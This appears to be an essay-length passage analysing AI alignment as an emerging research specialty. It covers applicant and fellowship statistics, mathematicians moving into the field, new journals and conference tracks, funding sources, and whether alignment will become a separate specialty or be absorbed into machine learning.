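David Edge, who co-wrote the history of radio astronomy, argued in a 1977 article called "Why I am not a co-citationist" that citation maps can't replace the study of what scientists do. Much of that work never reaches a reference list. For example, an astronomer might learn to build a receiver by visiting another laboratory and cite nobody for it. *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986) supports Edge. It examined papers for signs of influence and found that very little of that influence appeared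 in their references.

Someone who has only a network map of a field may credit a laboratory's prominence entirely to its ideas, even if funding contributed to it. *Knowledge and structures of scientific growth measurement of a cancer problem domain* analysed 656 articles from 1970 to 1974 on reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The large laboratories of the US National Cancer Institute looked prominent in the networks. But the institute was also paying generously for research on the theory that viruses cause cancer, and the research it funded produced articles that other scientists cited.

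Citation maps can still be useful to historians. In 1979 Sullivan and colleagues found that a history based on citations agreed closely with one based on other sources. Edge's objection is strongest for new specialties, where researchers may talk to each other for years before they publish much, and the first cluster may be one laboratory citing itself.

### An early-warning signature for AI topics

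AI researchers publish quickly, so their field is a good place to try to detect new topics early. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025 and found that some topics stayed small for years and then surged. Fewer than 340 papers a year had keywords about language models until 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, grew more steadily, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

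Khanbayov and Kurban proposed four signs that a topic is about to surge:

1. It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
2. Its number of papers grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
3. It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
4. It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They set these thresholds with data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and checked which topics had at least tripled by 2025. The signature flagged 71 topics, and 19 of them (27 percent) tripled, compared with 30 of all 223 topics (13.5 percent). It flagged 63 percent of the topics that tripled and missed the other 11.

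This is a useful improvement on chance, but the test was easier than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban chose the four signs after examining five topics that had surged, including large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of building three-dimensional scenes. Both took off after 2022, so their choice drew on some of the events the test was meant to predict. The conferences also accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of papers on a topic could triple while its share of all papers rose by only about a third.

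In 2025, 126 topics matched the signature. If the earlier success rate holds, about 34 of them will triple. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend watching several in 2026–2028, including AI agents, world models (which predict how an environment will change), and reasoning, which grew from 47 papers to 216 in a year. They also expect mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, to grow from 100 papers in 2025 to perhaps 300–500 a year by 2027.

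The signature missed the broader topic of interpretability, which more than quadrupled after 2022, because the word "interpretability" was too old to count as recent. It can flag a new name for part of an old subject while missing the subject as a whole. If Abbott is right that scholars often rediscover old ideas under new names, this mistake will be common.

### Comparing established subfields

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, started instead with established subfields. They divided 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024 into general AI, computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, and web search and information retrieval. They compared these subfields on twelve measures of impact, collaboration and authorship.

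All five drew increasingly on other disciplines but grew less alike. Computer vision had the greatest academic impact. Research on the web and information retrieval depended heavily on industry, while collaboration with industry declined in machine learning.

These comparisons show how much mature subfields can differ, so a new specialty doesn't have to resemble any one of them. But Li and colleagues assigned papers to subfields by conference, so their method can't detect a specialty without its own conference. It would count most of the AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS as machine learning.

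### Why a surge is not yet a specialty

A topic can grow quickly without a new specialty forming, because many people use the same tool. Language models spread to computer vision conferences after 2022, but a vision researcher who starts using one usually keeps the same job, colleagues and students. The methods papers in Small and Griffith's biomedical cluster are another example, since thousands of biologists measured protein in the same way without belonging to a specialty of protein measurement.

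A surge can also follow money, fashion or a mistake. Around 1970, papers on polywater, a supposed new form of water, received many citations from scientists attacking them. A citation count can't distinguish these from citations by people who want to continue the work.

Suppose 300 papers on a topic appear in one year. They might come from 300 people who each write one and then return to their usual subject, as most of Crane's rural sociologists did, or from 60 people who each write five, train students in the subject and help them find jobs. Both groups would produce the same burst of words, but only the second is on its way to meeting Mullins's test of regular training and recruitment.

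Researchers can use author lists to help separate the two cases if they follow the same people for long enough. They could take everyone who published on a topic in its first year of rapid growth and check how many were still working on it five years later. Conference papers don't record who supervised whom or what jobs the students found, so researchers would also need to look those up elsewhere.

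## Who enters AI alignment

Fellowship programmes record some information that author lists lack, such as how many people apply, how far they get and where some of them work afterwards. These records can help test what four of the theories predict about who enters AI alignment.

| Theory | Who should enter | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Role hybridization | People from well-regarded fields with few posts, who keep their old methods | Most entrants had good prospects where they were, or drop their old methods and retrain |
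| Crowding | Early-career and less established researchers from fields short of posts | Established researchers enter just as readily, or fields with healthy job markets send just as many people |
| Pivot penalty | People from many fields, with those from nearby ones such as machine learning doing best | People from distant fields do equally well after they enter |
| Scientific/intellectual movements | High-status converts early on, with others following | The field grows large before eminent people join |

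Most of the figures cover AI safety as a whole, and the programmes collected them to improve their own selection, not to study careers.

### Applicants and their degrees

The most complete figures come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with mentors in AI safety. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* tracks everyone who applied for summer 2026.

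| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one mentor ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications rose from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 1,454 for summer 2025 and about 2,200 for summer 2026. Doctoral-level applicants rose from 20 percent of the total in 2024 to 27 percent in 2025, so their number grew by about two thirds while the number of other applicants grew by 12 percent. MATS wrote that the doctoral share had shrunk, but that conclusion depends on the summer 2026 figures, which add up to only 75 percent.

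Nearly three quarters of the applicants to MATS for summer 2025 were below doctoral level. The crowding theory predicts this, but MATS offers training and a modest stipend, which would attract mainly young people whatever was happening in other fields. Other programmes attract more experienced people. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a small programme with 298 applicants, about half of whom had PhDs. Some were senior researchers or engineers at companies such as Nvidia and Meta. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offered grants of up to £1 million, and its grantees include professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford.

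A better test would compare the fields that applicants come from. If a shortage of posts is driving people into alignment, applications should have risen faster from physics than from fields that are still hiring. MATS's tables give applicants' degrees but not their subjects or ages, so they don't allow this comparison. Doctoral applications rose as American research funding became less certain, but AI was also improving quickly at the time, which could have attracted the same people even if funding had been secure.

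### Is alignment itself crowded?

MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 percent of applicants, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. The rate for summer 2026 is between 4.3 and 7 percent, so it is unclear whether entry has become harder since 2025.

Other programmes turn away most applicants too. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and at most 7.5 percent of the applications succeeded. SPAR matches people with mentors for research projects. Its *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten. Projects drew between five and 249 applicants. SPAR says that well-known mentors and prestigious organizations usually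 attract the most applicants, so people are competing partly for prestige.

Low acceptance rates alone don't show that alignment is crowded, because many of the people these programmes reject may not be qualified. MATS's mentors ranked 189 applicants for summer 2026, and the 63 who got no offer went on a waiting list. So for every two offers, there was at least one more applicant the mentors considered suitable. The real surplus is probably larger, because mentors have little reason to rank many more applicants than they have places for.

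Some applicants wait for a place and reapply, much as physicists wait in postdoctoral posts. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people in the summer 2026 pool, about 26 percent, had applied before.

Unlike university departments, some of these programmes can add places quickly. MATS has moved to three rounds a year. Iliad (2026), which runs fellowships in applied mathematics for alignment, added three rounds in late 2026 because of the number and quality of its applicants. But funding is less steady. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar grant programme is unlikely in 2026.

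People admitted to AI safety training programs seem to find work in the field. MATS reports that 80 percent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. In a 2024 MATS survey, 78 percent of the 72 respondents worked on alignment or the control of AI systems, but only 46 percent of alumni responded. If none of the others did such work, the true share would be about 36 percent. Over 35 percent of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety.

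So competition seems to be high among people trying to enter alignment, but not yet among those who have already trained. There may also be too few jobs but enough problems to work on. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* argues that researchers have approached alignment from only a handful of angles, and that a few ideas from other disciplines could make a large difference.

### Nearby and distant fields

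MATS builds a penalty for distance into its selection for experimental work, its largest track. It gives each applicant a score,

score = 0.50 × *mR* + 0.35 × *T* + 0.15 × *S*

where *R* is research skill, *T* is technical skill and *S* is soft skills. The multiplier *m* is 1 if the applicant's experience matches the research directly, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. Half of *T* is machine-learning engineering, 30 percent is software engineering and 20 percent is mathematics.

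Suppose a physicist scores 9 for research, 4 for machine learning, 6 for software, 10 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. A machine-learning graduate scores 7, 8, 7, 6 and 7 on the same criteria. Without the multiplier, the physicist would win by 7.6 to 7.1. If MATS judges the physicist's experience to be distant, the multiplier lowers the physicist's score to 5.8 and the graduate wins.

This may be a sensible way to choose fellows, but it makes the pivot penalty hard to test. If most fellows come from machine learning, that could be because such people do better research or because the formula favours them.

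Across three rounds of fellows, MATS (2026) found that scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. Coding skill, which is common among people from nearby fields, may therefore help more with entry than with research. But MATS admitted few people with low scores, and a test can't predict much among people who all did well on it. Mentors who study the inside of models put a lot of weight on mathematics, while those who work on control and oversight prefer software engineering.

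MATS also found that references from people at AI safety organizations were more strongly associated with selection than other references. This resembles the finding that a letter from someone in the new discipline removes much of the disadvantage for doctoral applicants who change field. Again, the letter could be evidence that the applicant knows the field or only that they have good connections.

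Conference papers suggest that most people who publish on AI safety have changed field only slightly. Of 954 safety papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026, only 150 involved a known safety organization, training programme or funder. Many of the others presumably came from machine-learning researchers who added a safety topic to their other work. Both are machine-learning conferences, so this sample would leave out philosophers and economists who publish elsewhere.

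### Pay and prestige

Ben-David and Collins's physiologists moved into a field with less prestige than their own, so they had a reason to keep their old identity. A physicist or mathematician who joins an AI company today may be moving up, at least in pay. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes a stipend equivalent to about $200,000 a year and says some companies offer top AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. MATS pays its fellows $5,000 a month plus housing and meals. Some alignment work is not well paid, and the largest packages may go mainly to people who make AI more capable.

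If people are moving up, Bourdieu's theory implies that they must win recognition on their new colleagues' terms. MATS's formula fits this, since machine-learning engineering accounts for 17.5 percent of the total score and mathematics for 7 percent, which gives a mathematician who wants a place good reason to learn engineering. AISI's grants, by contrast, let a professor apply familiar methods to alignment without giving up a university post. We might therefore expect companies to absorb newcomers and universities to produce more hybrids, though nobody seems to have compared them.

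Pay does not always bring prestige, and many mathematicians distrust AI companies. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that the companies' goals had diverged from those of mathematicians. A mathematician who moves to an AI company could gain standing among AI researchers but lose it among former colleagues.

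### Mathematicians after the results of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture about arrangements of points. In September the company announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Two days later, the number theorist Ken Ono told an audience at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

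This is a strong push, but it sends people in several directions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports mathematicians leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups that build AI for mathematics. Ono joined one of these start-ups, Axiom Math, after about 30 years of research. In *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, an academic mathematician writes that leading colleagues are going to OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk of catastrophe.

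Many others are staying. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, many of whom were optimistic about their own work. Several thought AI would be bad at building new theories, even if it was good at solving problems. If they are right, AI resembles a sudden influx of researchers who specialize in solving problems, and Borjas and Doran's model predicts that mathematicians will move towards theory before they leave mathematics. That option will disappear if AI becomes good at theory too.

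In August, about 40 mathematicians met at OpenAI to discuss the future of their field, and one suggestion was that it should turn to AI safety. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) also lists other futures they considered. Mathematics might become more like software engineering, with hundreds of people working on one problem, or more like the work of a museum curator, with mathematicians selecting from what AI discovers.

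In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) tries to make that move easier. Levine arranges the survey by mathematical field, so that readers can go straight to their own, and ends each section with an open problem that requires no experience in AI safety. For logicians, the example is FairBot, a program that can read another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it.

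Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other before it cooperates. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". The system can prove that if the statement has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate. Levine asks how long such a proof has to be, which a logician could study with familiar tools.

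This is close to what role hybridization predicts, but an invitation doesn't show that people have accepted it. The published accounts describe individual moves and give no totals. They support the claim that AI's results are drawing mathematicians towards AI, but are much weaker evidence that mathematicians are moving towards alignment.

### New roles or new jobs?

Jacob Tsimerman is the most prominent mathematician to have moved into AI alignment. He won a Fields Medal in July 2026 for work in number theory and geometry, then announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. Cohen (2026) says in the Wall Street Journal article *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* that Tsimerman is on leave from the University of Toronto and wants to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to study AI.

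In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman says he looks for areas where tools he already knows would help but nobody has tried them. He hopes proofs can guarantee that systems of many AI agents won't behave in unintended ways. He already had a post, so the part of Ben-David and Collins's theory about scarce openings doesn't apply to him. So far he has changed jobs and intends to create a hybrid, which they would count as a new role only if other people could train for it.

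The physicist Eva Silverstein works on alignment while keeping her job in physics at Stanford. She and her Stanford colleague Surya Ganguli have an AISI grant to make the training of AI systems more predictable. Training normally uses an optimizer, a procedure that adjusts a model step by step, and researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions it will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimizer called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, researchers might be able to steer training away from misaligned solutions. This combination of physics and alignment is so far a new method and not yet an occupation, so it resembles Fechner's psychophysics more than Wundt's laboratory.

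The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are in a similar position. In their AISI project, they use mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives affect behaviour, to work out how to control AI systems. They also study "memory design", because developers can make an AI system forget things, but an employer can't make an employee forget. They remain economists, and the grant lets them try a new problem at little risk.

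The crowding theory better fits a less eminent researcher, a commenter on *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* who was leaving a postdoc in mathematical physics for AI safety work. The theory predicts that a shortage of permanent posts will push out early-career researchers like this one, but the commenter didn't say whether the job market was the reason.

Iliad's fellowships may do more than any of these moves to create a hybrid role, because they train groups of people in applied mathematics for alignment. The *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* was a similar six-week programme for mathematicians and physicists, run with PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into alignment. It paid participants $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority, so it was open to established researchers as well as students.

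Tsimerman also told Understanding AI that he wanted to use his publicity to direct people into AI safety. Frickel and Gross would expect a high-status convert to recruit others, but Tsimerman came late, since about 600 people already worked on technical AI safety in 2025. Outsiders started the work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organizations in the field, began in 2000 under Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no academic standing. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, when the field was still tiny and before it grew quickly. This history supports the idea that prestige helps a movement, but not that eminent people must begin it.

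### Concern about catastrophe

These theories explain moves mainly by careers, resources and reputation, but many people who enter alignment say they did so because they think AI could kill or disempower humanity. Tsimerman has written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize, to join OpenAI* reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time. Levine worries that companies and governments will hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until people have little influence over them.

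We can't take such statements at face value, partly because programmes select for them. Anthropic looks for fellows who are motivated by reducing catastrophic risks, and MATS scores applicants' accounts of how their work would help, so an applicant who mainly wanted a well-paid job in AI would know to make similar statements.

What people do afterwards is better evidence. In MATS's 2024 survey, only one respondent (1.4 percent) worked on making AI more capable. Many of the others probably had skills that would have helped them get such jobs, and we would expect more of them to have taken one if pay and prestige were all that mattered. People who did may have been less likely to answer the survey, but the result still suggests that concern about AI affects which jobs people choose.

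Concern about AI can also keep people out of alignment research. *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* suggests that persuading mathematicians not to join AI companies would be easier than recruiting them to alignment research. Some commenters wanted mathematicians to work on enhancing human intelligence instead, because they doubted that anyone could solve alignment in time. Someone who shares Tsimerman's fears could therefore campaign against AI companies or join one.

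Career motives are also hard to separate from concern about catastrophe. Tsimerman expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he has stopped taking graduate students because they may be preparing for careers that won't exist. The same belief about AI's progress makes catastrophe seem more urgent and a career in mathematics less attractive. Researchers could survey mathematicians now about whether they fear for their profession and for humanity, then see in a few years who has moved into alignment. If those who fear only for their profession move as often as those who fear for both, concern about catastrophe matters less than entrants say it does.

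## Whether AI alignment will last as a specialty

AI alignment's training programmes reject most applicants, but a popular field may not last. The theories suggest six signs that a field could outlive its founders.

| Sign | Theory behind it | Alignment in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular training | Theory groups | Several short programmes, few doctorates |
| Posts named for the specialty | Role hybridization | Common in companies and nonprofits, rare in universities |
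| Journals and conferences | Theory groups | A conference track since 2025 and a journal that is just starting |
| A shared programme | Theory groups | A shared aim without agreed methods |
| Several independent employers | Scientific/intellectual movements, and Abbott's account of why disciplines survive | Many employers, but few sources of money |
| Students who train students | Role hybridization | Under way for a few years |

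### Training and posts

Much of the specialized training in alignment takes only weeks. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that the MATS programme, which starts with 12 weeks of mentored research, has had 446 fellows in four years. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* is an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings. Short courses suit people who already know machine learning or mathematics, but this means that most of their training comes from other disciplines.

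Doctoral training in the field is rarer and less secure. The University of York's *Safe AI PhD* prepares students to check the safety of AI systems for companies, regulators and the public sector, which partly overlaps with alignment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has offered fellowships in AI safety since 2021, but its *Technical PhD Fellowships* will take no applications in autumn 2026 and gives no date for resuming. It lists 15 doctoral fellows, eight from the class of 2022 and two from the class of 2025. They presumably take their degrees in existing subjects such as computer science, so alignment doesn't yet have Turner's loop, in which people with a particular named degree hold the posts that award it.

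The names of professorships are a poor guide to whether AI alignment will last as a specialty. A count of chairs with "alignment" in the title would miss a five-year chair in "Trustworthy AI", which University of Waterloo's *New O’Donovan Chair to lead AI research in trust and safety* (2025) announces for an engineer whose laboratory works on safe and human-aligned decision-making. The count would include the chair for "AI Alignment and Consciousness Research" that Sofia University has had since March 2026, although its holder's background is in subjects such as transpersonal psychology and strategic foresight.

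The evidence is better that students have begun to train students. About 10 percent of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, whose staff now mentor new fellows. Zhijing Jin, a 2022 Future of Life Institute fellow, is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and has a laboratory that publishes on AI safety. Ben-David and Collins would call these people followers. But a fellow can become a mentor within a few years, so alignment could pass through several generations while its founders are still at work. Most of the founders have not yet left, so it is too early to know whether alignment would continue without them, as experimental psychology did without Wundt.

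### A conference track and a journal

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has had a special track on alignment at its annual conference since 2025. The call for the 2027 conference requires authors to choose between this track and the main one (AAAI, 2026). Reviewers will ask whether authors relate their paper to the field of alignment and discuss earlier approaches. A machine-learning researcher who hasn't read the alignment literature is therefore at a disadvantage, as an outsider would be in any established specialty.

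The track may be a step towards a separate conference. AAAI wrote in its 2025 proceedings that it had "incubated numerous AI sub-disciplines and conferences". Alignment researchers also have their own workshop series, and London became the sixth city to host it with the *London Alignment Workshop* in March 2026.

*The Alignment Journal* started with eight senior editors and took papers by invitation, with plans to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. *An Alignment Journal*, a post about the project, explains that researchers might need it because workshop papers don't count as formal publications for promotion, and universities give experts little credit for reviewing work on internet forums. A journal should therefore help most with university positions, the sign of a lasting specialty that alignment most clearly lacks. At least four of the senior editors, like Wundt, do new work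 while holding professorships in older disciplines, such as statistics and theoretical neuroscience.

The journal and the conference track define the field differently. AAAI's track welcomes papers on governance, emotional reliance on chatbots and the effects of AI on work. The journal is unlikely to review papers on governance or ethics for now, and the papers it publishes should make claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. It will decline benchmarks, as well as interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Riedel, one of its managing editors, has written that alignment has "contentious boundaries" and that being seen as even slightly soft could hurt the journal at first. Bourdieu would have called this a contest over what counts as good science. The disagreement also suggests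 that alignment researchers share a goal more than they share a programme in Mullins's sense, from which a student could learn what kind of work to do and how to do it.

### Who writes the papers

A language model sorted the 2,328 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026 into 17 areas. The table gives some of these areas to show which kinds of work have grown.

| Area | Papers | Share |
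|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 286 | 12% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw for study) | 5 | 0.2% |

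Dedicated safety organizations account for a shrinking share of this work. In 2019, known safety organizations, training programmes or funders backed five of the nine safety papers (56 percent). In 2026, they backed 150 of the 954 papers with available texts (16 percent). Nine papers is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop. If the underlying share had already been 16 percent in 2019, the probability of at least five of nine papers having such backing would have been less than 1 percent.

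The dedicated organizations were growing quickly too. The number of papers they backed rose 30-fold, while the number they did not back rose about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. Over the whole period, MATS was the main organization behind 48 papers, the Montreal AI institute Mila behind 46, and Google DeepMind behind 42. Company researchers also join or mentor many projects that others lead. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

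Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, is credited in the acknowledgments of 120 papers. The next most frequent philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. About 95 percent of the safety papers don't credit Open Philanthropy. The search could miss acknowledgments near the end of a paper, so the true number of papers crediting it is probably higher, but most people who publish on safety seem to have other sources of money.

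This growth outside the dedicated organizations could mean that alignment researchers have persuaded others that their problems matter. It could also mean that machine learning is absorbing alignment as another topic its researchers can work on without changing jobs. Or people may be using the label more loosely. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* observes that "AI alignment" once referred to abstract ideas about future systems and now has concrete forms, such as fine-tuning chatbots. Someone who makes a chatbot follow instructions better can now reasonably call that alignment, even if they have no interest in more powerful systems.

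Absorption probably explains much of the growth. Machine-learning researchers already had reasons to study the largest areas, since a company wants to understand its models and protect them from attack whatever it thinks about catastrophe. The areas closest to alignment researchers' particular worries, such as scheming and control, are tiny. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a precedent for absorption. Paul Christiano, now an adviser to the journal, originated the method at OpenAI. It became the main technique for aligning chatbots, and engineers can use it without thinking of themselves as alignment researchers.

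Success and absorption may look the same for years. Telling them apart would require tracking how many of the people who wrote those 804 papers publish on safety again and train students in it. The looser-label explanation is easier to check, because the model that sorted the papers also scored how central safety was to each one, on a seven-point scale. If scores for outsiders' papers have fallen since 2019, part of the growth comes from looser use of the label.

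### Money from a few sources

The dedicated organizations depend heavily on Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The table combines these figures with *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates of what other philanthropic funders give, in millions of dollars.

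| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Others | about 60 | about 80 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from about 70 percent to 56 percent. The estimates are rough and count some money twice, because some funders give through others. They also leave out government funding and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

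The new money may not make the field much more secure, because it may depend on the share prices of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says more donations could follow when Anthropic sells shares to the public. If two funders each have a 10 percent chance of stopping their grants in a given year, and their reasons are unrelated, the chance that both stop that year is only 1 percent. If both depend on those share prices, the chance could be close to 10 percent.

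Government funding also depends partly on the companies. UK AISI put together £27 million for its Alignment Project, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and further money from Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The chipmaker Nvidia is also giving UK safety researchers $250 million of computing power over five years (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*).

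Companies have commercial reasons to keep funding some alignment work, because customers want models that follow instructions. They have less reason to fund research that might suggest they should slow down. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the announcement of a large new nonprofit for alignment research, argues that safety work at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. The nonprofit's founders stayed independent partly so that they could speak out if they found only obstacles. The Future of Life Institute requires its fellows to agree to donate half their pay if they join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic within two years of finishing. This protects the fellows' independence, but it also discourages them from working for some of the field's largest employers.

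Even a plateau in funding could make jobs scarce, as it did for American physicists around 1970. If Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion again in 2027, the organizations it supports could keep their staff but would have far fewer new jobs to offer, just as larger classes of fellows were finishing. For now, however, Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them.

### Cluster or specialty?

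Alignment resembles Mullins's last stage, the specialty, in several ways. Its members work at many institutions, and programmes recruit regularly. Most MATS alumni work in the field, and many have jobs that did not exist ten years ago, in companies, nonprofits and government. The 150 papers from 2026 that had dedicated backing must have had several hundred authors between them, which is enough for a specialty on most estimates.

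But some of the field still looks more like a cluster, where a few centres do much of the research and training. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. Its founders come from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, another start-up that MATS alumni co-founded. They argue that groups in separate organizations might exchange ideas only every six months, which would be too slow if superintelligence arrives within a few years. Bringing people together could speed up the research, but a bad decision at one organization would then affect more of the field.

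Some people have also held roles in several of these institutions. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, held the same post at UK AISI and advises the journal. Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment, is a founder of Resolution and a senior editor of the journal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT is another senior editor and co-chairs AAAI's alignment track. Crane found a similar pattern among rural sociologists, where a few highly productive people connected most of the rest.

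Alignment is probably late in the cluster stage, with the parts inside companies already close to being a specialty. How we classify it depends on whether we accept a job title at an AI company as a recognized role. Mullins required institutions to recognize the role but did not say they had to be universities, so such a job could count. Abbott gives universities more weight in explaining why disciplines survive. A company can also end a research programme quickly.

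### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | Theory that favours it | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialty | Theory groups and role hybridization | Universities advertise posts in alignment and fill them with people who trained in it |
| Absorption into machine learning | The reward system of science | Safety papers keep increasing, but few of their authors attend alignment meetings or train students in the subject |
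| Division into several specialties | Abbott's account of specialization | Governance, evaluation or interpretability gets its own degrees, journals and jobs |
| Decline | Crane's last stage, and Frickel and Gross's second proposition | New ideas become rarer, or grants fall, before the number of papers does |

The reward system favours absorption into machine learning because researchers in that field give credit for good work on safety without asking its author to join another field. Ben-David and Collins's theory also suggests absorption when people would lose little by adopting their new colleagues' identity, and a machine-learning researcher who studies safety may not need a new identity. Universities may be starting to treat safety as part of a general training in AI. According to the University of Chicago's *UChicago launches new master’s degree in applied AI* (2026), one of the four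 core courses in its new degree will cover security, safety and governance.

Other universities are setting up separate programmes for parts of the field. Oxford University's *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026) announces a master's degree in AI governance. The *AI Evaluation Programme* describes itself as a first step towards making AI evaluation and safety a formal academic discipline. These would be cases of ordinary specialization rather than a fractal split.

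Decline seems the least likely of the four outcomes in the next few years, because funding and the number of papers are growing so fast. But neither reliably shows whether a field is declining, since the rural sociologists Crane studied kept their funding and kept publishing after new ideas had become rarer.

These outcomes can also happen together. Machine learning could take over robustness and much of interpretability, governance could move to schools of public policy, and a smaller group could remain to study how to align systems more capable than people. On the present evidence, this mixture seems more likely than any of the four outcomes alone. The remaining group would depend most on philanthropy, because companies and established disciplines would have the least reason to pay for its work. For example, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over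 two years for Redwood Research, which pioneered work on control, while the three conferences have accepted only nine papers on control in eight years.

### When AI systems do the research

All these theories assume that people do the research, and Mullins's model depends heavily on researchers training students. Senior researchers who can give experiments to AI agents have less need for students, so the field may lose its main way of producing new researchers.

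Resolution, an early case, is investing heavily in automated research. Up to $52 million of its $160 million grant depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. It does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for young researchers, and that healthy sciences have historically had strong ties between generations. They suggest that others create postdoc-like positions for young people with their own ideas.

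Under the equation for recruitment by contact, a field with Price's yearly rates of 17 percent joining and 10 percent leaving levels off at 41 percent of the people who could have joined. If automation cut recruitment to 12 percent and departures stayed the same, the field would level off at 17 percent of those people. If recruitment fell below 10 percent, the field would eventually have no human researchers left, even if its output kept growing.

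Publication counts would then stop being a useful sign of a specialty, because three hundred papers in a year might come from ten people with a lot of computing power. Co-authorship networks could also become sparser, because a researcher who once needed a statistician might ask an AI system instead. If missing expertise causes most of the pivot penalty, such help should make alignment easier to enter from a distant field, but also easier to leave.

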